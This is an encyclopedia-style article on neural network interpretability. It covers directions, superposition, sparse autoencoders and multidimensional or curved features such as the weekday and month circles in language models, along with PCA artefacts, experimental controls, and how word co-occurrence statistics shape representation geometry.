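# Non-sparse features and subspace methods in neural network interpretability

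## Activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. At each step, a network holds a long list of numbers, and nothing in the list marks where one concept ends and another begins, so researchers have to choose a unit for dividing it. Since the early 2020s, most have treated each concept as a direction and assumed that only a few concepts are present at a time. The sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool for finding concepts without labels, relies on both assumptions. Several newer methods use most of the same mathematics but work with something larger: a plane or a higher-dimensional subspace, a curved surface, a region of the space, or a component that is active almost all the time.

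### Activation space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector of *d* numbers, called the activation, for each token. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model, has *d* = 768, and larger models have several thousand. These vectors lie in a *d*-dimensional space called activation space.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the activation that researchers study most is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out a normalisation step, as two additions:

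h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the stream. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding of the input token plus the outputs of all earlier components. This gives some reason to hope that an activation is a sum of meaningful parts.

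A direction is a vector v of length 1. The dot product v · x measures how far an activation x extends along v, and multiplying v by that number gives the projection of x onto v. A subspace extends this to several directions. If the columns of a matrix V are *k* directions at right angles to one another, Vᵀx lists the *k* coordinates of x within the subspace they span, and VVᵀx is the point of the subspace nearest to x. The remainder, x − VVᵀx, lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of vectors at right angles to the whole subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides a language model's activation space into a concept subspace and a complement that should contain no information about the concept. It gives a concept with *c* possible values *c* − 1 dimensions, so singular versus plural needs a single direction.

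Principal component analysis (PCA) uses data to choose a subspace. Its first component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping two or three components lets people plot the activations. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled sentence templates with different ages, temperatures, days and colours, ran the sentences through Llama 3.1-8B, and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19. The projected activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together. However, PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not correspond to meaning, and it returns at most *d* directions.

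A pattern in a plot, or a probe (a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations), shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the activation mid-computation and observe the output. In steering, they typically add a multiple of some direction. In ablation, they subtract the projection onto a direction or subspace. In an interchange intervention, they take the activation x′ from a second input and copy only the part inside a subspace, which replaces x with x + VVᵀ(x′ − x). If the subspace encodes only the subject's grammatical number, the verb's number should change and the rest of the sentence should not.

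### One concept, one direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. An early piece of evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to single words: subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the one for "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state the general form. If features (their word for the properties that a network represents) have strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on, the activation is

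x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Whether a text is sarcastic is surely a complicated, nonlinear function of its words, but only the last step, from the strength of the feature to the activation, has to be linear. One argument for expecting features to be stored linearly is that each layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can detect such a feature in a single step.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three meanings of "linear" representation. In the first, differences such as queen − king and woman − man all lie along one line. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a fixed steering vector changes the concept without changing others. They defined a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept, and proved that a shared direction among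 output-word vectors yields the probe, while a shared direction among context vectors yields the steering vector. They found such directions for a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2.

The same work shows that stretching and shearing the output-word vectors leaves every predicted probability unchanged if the context vectors are transformed to compensate. Training therefore does not determine which concepts are at right angles. Park and colleagues proposed a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are orthogonal, but most later work uses the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

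Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which they work for some concepts. Successful probes and steering vectors support the weak version, and most methods that use units larger than a single direction are compatible with it. There are a growing number of counterexamples to the strong version.

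### More directions than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles, and a language model has to represent far more than a few thousand features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly orthogonal. A feature that is present then makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly present too. This interference is small if few features are present at once.

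Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in very small networks. Each network compresses a vector f of synthetic features into a lower-dimensional vector Wf, then reconstructs f as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and b is a learned offset. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

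In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If each feature that is present has strength 1, an offset of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

| Features present | Dot products with directions 1 to 5 | After offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
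| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single feature cleanly, though slightly weakened, and does the same for two neighbouring features. When features 1 and 3 are both present, however, their sum points along direction 2, so the readout wrongly indicates feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the rest, two or more occur together on only about 8% of inputs, which a network can tolerate.

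The ReLU matters. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term rewards storing a feature and the second charges for every overlap, and for a purely linear network the charge always outweighs the gain. Such a network keeps the top few features and discards the rest, much as PCA does.

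Two random directions in *D* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (the dot product of unit vectors) of about 1/√*D*, which is under 0.02 for *D* = 4,096. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses this scaling to build artificial test data. The number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, but the number of features that a network can store and recover is smaller. Elhage and colleagues infer from a bound in compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the dimension when each feature is present with a fixed probability, though the factor rises steeply as features become rarer.

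Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual evidence for it is polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated concepts, but this has other possible causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the simplest. If two features lie along the two neuron axes of a plane, rotating both by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the feature directions are still orthogonal and don't overlap.

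### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had worked on this problem, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning, since the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a version cheap enough for the billions of activations that a language model produces. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, slightly simplified, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

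z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E turns an activation x of *d* numbers into a code z of *n* numbers, with *n* much larger than *d*. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent owns one column of the decoder matrix D, its decoder direction, usually fixed at length 1. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the decoder directions, each weighted by its latent, plus the constant vector b. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to minimise

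‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to name it.

The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty penalises the size of latents as well as their number, so it shrinks latents that ought to be large. TopK drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest latents for each input. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit across a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly. That number has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one near the threshold.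 Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term instead. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, and require the same of successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. They wanted to stop general latents from missing cases that more specific latents cover. In one of their ordinary SAEs, a latent for female words did not activate on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent had taken over that case. The nested objective reduced such failures but made reconstruction slightly worse.

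A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without helping anyone understand them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every point, and so reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single latent. Real dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly. When the same team replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. The fitted scaling curves also levelled off at an error that more latents would not remove. One explanation the team considered was that activations contain other kinds of structure.

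### Three ways of not being sparse

"Non-sparse" covers three departures from the standard picture, and they call for different remedies.

A concept may need several coordinates at once. For example, three colours at the corners of a triangle occupy a plane, and no single axis puts them in order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) revises the superposition hypothesis to allow for this. In its version, an activation is still a sum of many sparse, nearly orthogonal pieces, but a piece may be a vector of several numbers with its own small subspace. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) instead uses three colours in two dimensions to illustrate ordinary superposition, treating each colour as a separate feature. It can be hard to tell from the geometry which description is right. Checking whether two of the colours can be present together is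 a better guide than the shape of the plot.

A concept may also lie on a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a small network that predicts images of a car in a valley. The car's position is a single number, yet the activations for successive positions trace a curve. The intrinsic dimension of such a shape is the number of coordinates needed to move along it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds it. A circle, the shape that several language models give to the days of the week, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2. A curved concept always has an embedding dimension above 1, but a concept with an embedding dimension above 1 may fill its subspace without tracing a curve. Bhalla and colleagues extend the general formula to curves by writing the activation as a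 sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. "Manifold" here loosely means a curved low-dimensional set, and a concept stored as a direction is the case where the manifold is a straight ray. An SAE can still reconstruct a curved manifold, though often in fragments.

The third departure is that a feature may be a single direction and yet be active on most inputs. The toy networks either gave such features their own dimension or dropped them, because constant interference would raise the loss too much. SAEs also handle them badly, because the latent adds to the L1 penalty on nearly every token or, under TopK, takes up one of the *k* places. The SAE itself can also produce dense latents. Gao and colleagues found that latents became active on a large share of inputs when they raised *k* on GPT-2 small to 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

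The use of units larger than a single direction predates the direction-based methods it now competes with. Independent subspace analysis, applied to natural images around 2000, searches for groups of directions, where the groups are independent of one another but the directions within a group vary together. The group lasso, a statistical method from the same decade, replaces the L1 penalty with a sum of the lengths of blocks of coefficients, so that all the coefficients in a block are kept or set to zero together. Neuroscientists have long described population codes, in which each neuron responds most to its own preferred value of a quantity such as the direction of a movement. A single neuron's activity indicates the value only imprecisely, so the value has to be estimated from the joint activity of many neurons.

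## What counts as a multidimensional feature, and how to test for one

Any two directions span a plane, so finding information about a concept in a plane does not show that the plane is a single feature. It may contain two unrelated features that a researcher happened to plot together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues, gives a definition that excludes such cases and a way to measure how closely a set of activations fits that definition.

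### Irreducible features

In this definition, a feature assigns a vector f of one or more numbers to some inputs, and is active on those inputs only. Across many texts, the vectors form a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if one can rotate and shift the cloud and then split its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that the cloud is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent:

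p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

It is a mixture if b is zero on some share w of the inputs, and those inputs form a group apart from the rest:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here δ(b) places all its probability at b = 0, and p₁(a)δ(b) and p₂ do not overlap. The paper's example of a separable feature is latitude and longitude, because every place has both, but they are independent facts about it. Its example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, with one coordinate per breed, because a dog of one breed has zero in the coordinates for all the others. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

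Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues soften them into two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (the number of bits that a reveals about b) over all rotations and splits:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin, flat band:

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all vectors v and offsets c. ε sets the width of the band relative to the spread of the points, and the team used 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M. The team estimated S and M only in two dimensions. For S, they tried 1,000 rotation angles and computed the mutual information on a 40-by-40 grid. For M, they searched for the best band by gradient descent.

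Three simple clouds show why the definition needs both conditions. The values below follow from the formulas for ideal, noiseless shapes.

| Cloud | S | M at ε = 0.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | High at every rotation | 22% | Irreducible |
| Two independent Gaussian scalars | 0 | 8% | Separable |
| A cross: two Gaussian scalars, only one of them non-zero at a time | About 1 bit | 53% | Mixture |

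On the circle, knowing a leaves only two possible values of b, and this holds however the circle is rotated. The band containing the most points lies just inside the circle's edge, where the curve runs almost parallel to the band. The two independent scalars have an even lower mixture index than the circle, so only S shows that they are separate features. For the cross, only the mixture index shows that it isn't a true two-dimensional feature. Its coordinates are dependent, because whether a is zero determines whether b is, but a band along either arm contains slightly more than half the points.

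Both indices depend only on how the points are distributed, not on what the network does with them. Some rotation makes the coordinates of any Gaussian cloud independent, so the definition would count two numbers with a Gaussian joint distribution as two features even if the network used them together in every computation. Engels and colleagues considered a causal alternative, based on the smallest subspace in which an interchange intervention always transfers the answer from one prompt to another. Under this definition, a representation is multidimensional if that subspace has more than one dimension. They kept the statistical version because the causal one requires a chosen set of prompts, which rules out searching for features that nobody has thought of.

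### The circles of days and months

The team searched without labels by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examining what each group reconstructed. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the group was active, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, ranked by S × (1 − M), the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The team could not interpret many of the other high-scoring groups, and did not know whether this was due to a shortage of multidimensional features or a weakness of the method.

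They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

To intervene on Mistral and Llama, the team reduced the activations at the day or month token to their top five principal components and trained a linear probe to map them to the right point on a unit circle. They then replaced the circle coordinates for the original day with those for another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the plane alone encodes the day, the model should answer as though the prompt had named the new day. In early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation,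 and it usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the information to the final token. When the team moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

A probe trained on labelled days might find a circle that the model doesn't use. As a check, the team repeated the experiment with the plane from the unlabelled SAE search. At layer 8 of Mistral, this plane raised the new answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) above the old answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the labelled probe. The labelled probe stopped working when moved unchanged to layer 6, where the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32. This is good evidence that these models use the plane to do calendar sums, at least on these prompts.

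### Sums of manifolds

Irreducibility identifies a single unit. A description of a whole activation also has to specify how units combine. The sum of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues use for this, which they call an additive mixture, is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few active i

Each mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ places that point in activation space. We can write each term as Vᵢγᵢ(θ) + bᵢ, where θ is the coordinates along the manifold, the columns of Vᵢ are orthogonal directions, γᵢ traces the shape within the subspace they span, and bᵢ shifts it. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates in θ, and the embedding dimension is the number of columns in Vᵢ. For a circle of radius *r*, θ is an angle and γ(θ) = (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ). Colours in Llama 3.1-8B lie near a paraboloid, with hue varying around it and lightness along it, so they have an intrinsic dimension of 2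 and an embedding dimension of 3.

If every manifold is a ray, then θ is a single nonnegative number, Vᵢ has one column wᵢ, γᵢ(θ) = θ, and bᵢ = 0. Each term is then θᵢwᵢ, and the sum reduces to that of the linear representation hypothesis.

A feature's embedding dimension determines how much of the representation space it takes up. Superposition begins when the embedding dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than *d*, however few coordinates each concept has. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that fit into *d* dimensions still grows exponentially with *d*, but the exponent they could guarantee is inversely proportional to the square of the subspace's dimension, so it is a quarter as large for planes as for single directions. Their upper bound is far higher, but if the true number is close to the lower bound, training strongly favors representing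 each concept in as few dimensions as possible.

The formula alone does not determine how to divide a representation into manifolds. Two circles with independent angles trace a torus in four dimensions, which could be called a single manifold or the sum of two. The torus is separable, so the irreducibility test favours two circles. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a model for proving theorems and do not claim that networks follow it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the subspaces and the sparsity but do not assume a particular shape, so the points of an active feature may lie on a ring or fill the plane.

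### Categories as simplices

Some concepts have several values with no order among them, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. Park, Choe and colleagues' earlier theory relied on pairs such as "king" and "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) extends it to concepts like "is an animal" that have no such pair.

Under their new, stricter definition, moving an activation along the animal direction must make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. The team proved that, with a suitable choice of origin, such a direction has the same positive dot product with the output vector of every animal word, and a dot product of zero with that of every other word. The shared dot product sets the direction's length, so "animal" becomes a vector that can be added to or subtracted from others. A category is then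 a polytope with one corner for each of its values. In *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster on the same work, Park, Choe and colleagues state that *k* values form a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to *k* corners in *k* − 1 dimensions, if for any set of probabilities over those values there is a context that produces it. A similar shape appears in image classifiers, where training drives the final-layer activations of each class towards a corner of a simplex, a phenomenon known as neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes neural collapse and later work that extends it to language models.

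Hierarchy appears as right angles. If ℓ(animal) and ℓ(mammal) are the two vectors, the theory predicts

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The mammal vector has the same component along the animal direction as the animal vector does, and the part that distinguishes mammals from other animals is orthogonal to that direction. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors is also orthogonal to the animal vector. Park and colleagues reported this pattern for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Both the theory and these results concern only the last layer and the output vectors, not the intermediate layers.

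A multidimensional simplex is reducible in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because a flat slice through all but one of its corners leaves out only the points at the remaining corner. If the seven days formed a full simplex in six dimensions, with each day equally common, such a slice would hold six-sevenths of the points, for a mixture index of at least 86%. If they instead formed a seven-sided polygon in a plane, a line could pass through at most two corners, which hold 29% of the points. The irreducibility test would therefore break a category's polytope into its individual values, whereas Park and colleagues treat the whole polytope as the representation of one concept.

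### Shapes that come from the analysis

Much of the evidence for curves and circles is a PCA plot, and PCA draws curves from data that contain no concept at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes *n* random steps in a space with far more than *n* dimensions. Its position along component *k* after *t* steps is proportional to

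cos(π*kt*/*n*)

and component *k* accounts for a share 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, so the plot looks impressively low-dimensional. Since cos 2*u* = 2cos² *u* − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

The walk has almost no structure beyond nearby steps being close together and distant ones far apart. An arc in the activations for ages 1 to 100 may therefore show only that the model represents similar ages similarly. If the walk returns to its starting point, the leading components are a sine and a cosine of equal size, and the plot is a circle. The distances between the points are real, so calling these shapes artefacts can go too far. But the curve alone does not show that the model has learned a scale or has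 a mechanism that uses it.

Neuroscientists have had the same problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* shows that PCA yields oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that very different datasets can share the same principal components, so a component is weak evidence about what produced the data. In population genetics, wave patterns in PCA maps of human genetic variation resemble the sinusoids that PCA produces from spatially smooth data, though researchers had interpreted them as traces of particular migrations.

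The choice of inputs can also create order. If every prompt reads "On {day}, she missed her train", the day is almost the only thing that varies, so PCA will mostly pick up differences between days. Dalili and Mahdavi obtained the rings for days and months in Mistral 7B after centring the activations within each carrier sentence. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of the sentence, but it also removes variation that the model has to handle in ordinary text. Averaging can also produce a point far from any real activation. If a prompt mentions both Monday and Tuesday, and half the activations land near Monday and half near Tuesday, their mean lies halfway between, where there may be no activation at all. Similarly, almost all the points on a smooth curve drawn through seven averages have never been observed.

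### Controls

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, if rotations and reflections count as the same, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order. For months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. The weekday result is weaker evidence if the researcher could choose which plane to report. Someone who inspects four planes at each of 32 layers checks 128 planes, and would find the days in order by chance about 30% of the time if the planes were independent. Finding the months in order as well makes luck an unlikely explanation.

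Untrained networks and meaningless categories can test whether a pattern depends on training. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports rerunning the code behind Park and colleagues' simplex results on categories filled with random words, and on random, untrained output vectors. Both produced simplices and right angles much like the published ones. Part of the reason is that the method first whitens the output vectors, stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction, which pushes them towards right angles. Suppose that three words have orthogonal vectors a, b and c of length 1, and that an invented category's vector is their average, (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The category's vector is therefore exactly orthogonal to the difference between a and itself, as the hierarchy formula requires, even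 though the category is meaningless. Simplices also arise easily by chance, because a few random points in a space of 2,048 dimensions almost never lie inside one another's polytope.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and added three. Pairing each concept with a random parent destroyed the orthogonality, so high dimension alone does not explain it. Shuffling the output vectors among the words preserved it, which confirmed that nested word lists are enough to produce right angles. When Park removed the overlap by estimating the parent and child vectors from separate sets of words, only the real vectors stayed orthogonal. This supports the claim about hierarchy for output vectors, but gives much weaker support for the simplices, whose corners are also less distinct in practice than the theory predicts.

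The result may not extend to activations inside a network. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies an estimator from Park and colleagues to whitened activations for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. If the result held there, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector would be 0. It was about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones. The cosine would be −0.71 if the parent and child vectors were orthogonal and equal in length, so the vectors for a concept and its parent were nearly as unrelated as those for two random concepts.

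Tests with held-out contexts and matched baselines have also weakened the evidence that the weekday circle represents continuous time. That evidence came from Engels and colleagues, who found that in Mistral 7B "very early" moves a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moves it towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1-8B with 22 clock times and all seven days. The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

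An intervention gave the same result. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday activation along the ring hardly changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it the same distance along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. The team also took 49,678 web excerpts that end in a weekday, fitted the weekday subspace on a third of them and examined the rest. The activations formed seven clusters around the circle, with empty space between them. When the team replaced the final weekday with each of the others, they found that changing the context shifts the activations for all seven weekdays together without rotating them.

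Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. The states keep their calendar order in ordinary text, and the evidence that models use the plane to answer calendar questions still holds. But seven perfectly tight clusters would strictly count as a mixture, since a line through two of them separates those two days from the other five. The best-known example of an irreducible feature is therefore irreducible only to a degree, and its score depends on how widely the activations for each day spread.

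## Why training produces geometric structure

Language models represent weekdays and months in circles that follow calendar order, though nothing in their training directly rewards a circle. Superposition alone doesn't predict this order, because if a network only needs twelve directions that are nearly at right angles, the months can be assigned to them in any order. One explanation is based on how often words occur near one another in text.

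### Symmetry in word statistics

January turns up near February more often than near July. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. They measure it with

M(i, j) = 2(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and P(i)P(j) is the probability expected by chance. M is 0 at chance level and 1 for a pair that occurs three times as often as chance. Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce M. The shape of the embeddings therefore follows from the eigenvectors of M, the patterns that the matrix merely rescales. Each eigenvector gives one principal component, and the square root of its eigenvalue (the rescaling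 factor) sets the size of that component.

Four seasons with invented values are enough to show the effect.

| | M with winter | M with spring | M with summer | M with autumn | Resulting coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (0, 0.63, −0.22) |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | (−0.63, 0, 0.22) |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | (0, −0.63, −0.22) |

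M is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right. Multiplying M by (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine sampled at four points, gives the same pattern times 0.8. The sine pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.2, and the constant pattern drops out when the vectors are centred. The cosine and sine put the seasons in order around a circle, and the alternating pattern bends the circle into a saddle. The representations of months in real models form a similar saddle, which researchers call a Pringle. If every pair of different seasons had M = 0.4 instead, all three eigenvalues would be 0.6, and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron with no order. The circle appears because neighbouring seasons co-occur more than opposite ones.

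Karkada and colleagues proved that evenly spaced words on a cycle of any length get sine and cosine coordinates if the symmetry is exact and the embeddings have enough dimensions. For months and years, M falls off roughly exponentially with distance. Slow waves therefore have the largest amplitudes, so the first two components of the months form a plain circle and later ones add ripples. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of a few waves approximates a straight line.

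The team found the predicted curves in embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. Sinusoidal components are weak evidence by themselves, since PCA also produces them from random walks. But the team also measured the statistics that should cause them, and the curves are distorted where those statistics depart from symmetry. The Wikipedia curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb, and in Gemma this distortion fades over the layers when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so the evidence for Gemma is that its curves have the predicted shape.

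The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. When the team set every month–month entry of M to chance level, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle. Other words supplied the order, because "ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The team proved that, in a simplified vocabulary where only the season affects co-occurrence, the important eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so the 144 month–month entries eventually make no difference.

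*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and tests how closely real text fits the assumption. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the average M at each calendar distance explained 87% of the variance in the individual entries for months. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, co-occurrence stays roughly the same under transposition and inversion, so the theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor. The learned embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

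### Whether superposition can explain the arrangement

The ordered circles have also prompted an objection to describing activations as a list of sparse features. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* imagines an SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and has an exact verbal description of every latent. Using only those descriptions and the knowledge that the directions are nearly orthogonal, someone could build a new activation space with the same features active on the same inputs. The weekdays would be arranged randomly in that space, and a network could do less with them. Adding the decoder matrix to the descriptions would restore the order, but a huge table of numbers is no more of an explanation than the network's own weights. The post adds that two-dimensional maps of SAE directions show rich structure, when they should show only noise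 if the explanation were complete.

The theory of superposition might need extending, or a different theory might replace it. The post illustrates replacement with a space in which distance measures difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other blue things and near those about other boats. An SAE might pick out both clusters and seem to work well, although they would only be a by-product of how the space is organised.

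One possible reply is that correlations between features determine the arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had seen signs of this in their toy networks. When there was no room to keep correlated features orthogonal, the networks placed them close together, and with still less room they merged them into a single principal component. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, develop the idea with real text. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on lists of ones and zeros that record which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The reconstruction of word i is

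f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum over the other words is the interference, which is mere noise if words occur independently. But suppose two words always occur together and share one direction, each with a vector of length 0.71. Each word then contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both come out at exactly 1. The shared direction also needs only half the total squared weight of two separate directions of length 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours it. The general result for linear autoencoders is that if the data span only *m* dimensions, a network can reconstruct any number of features perfectly with a total squared weight of *m*.

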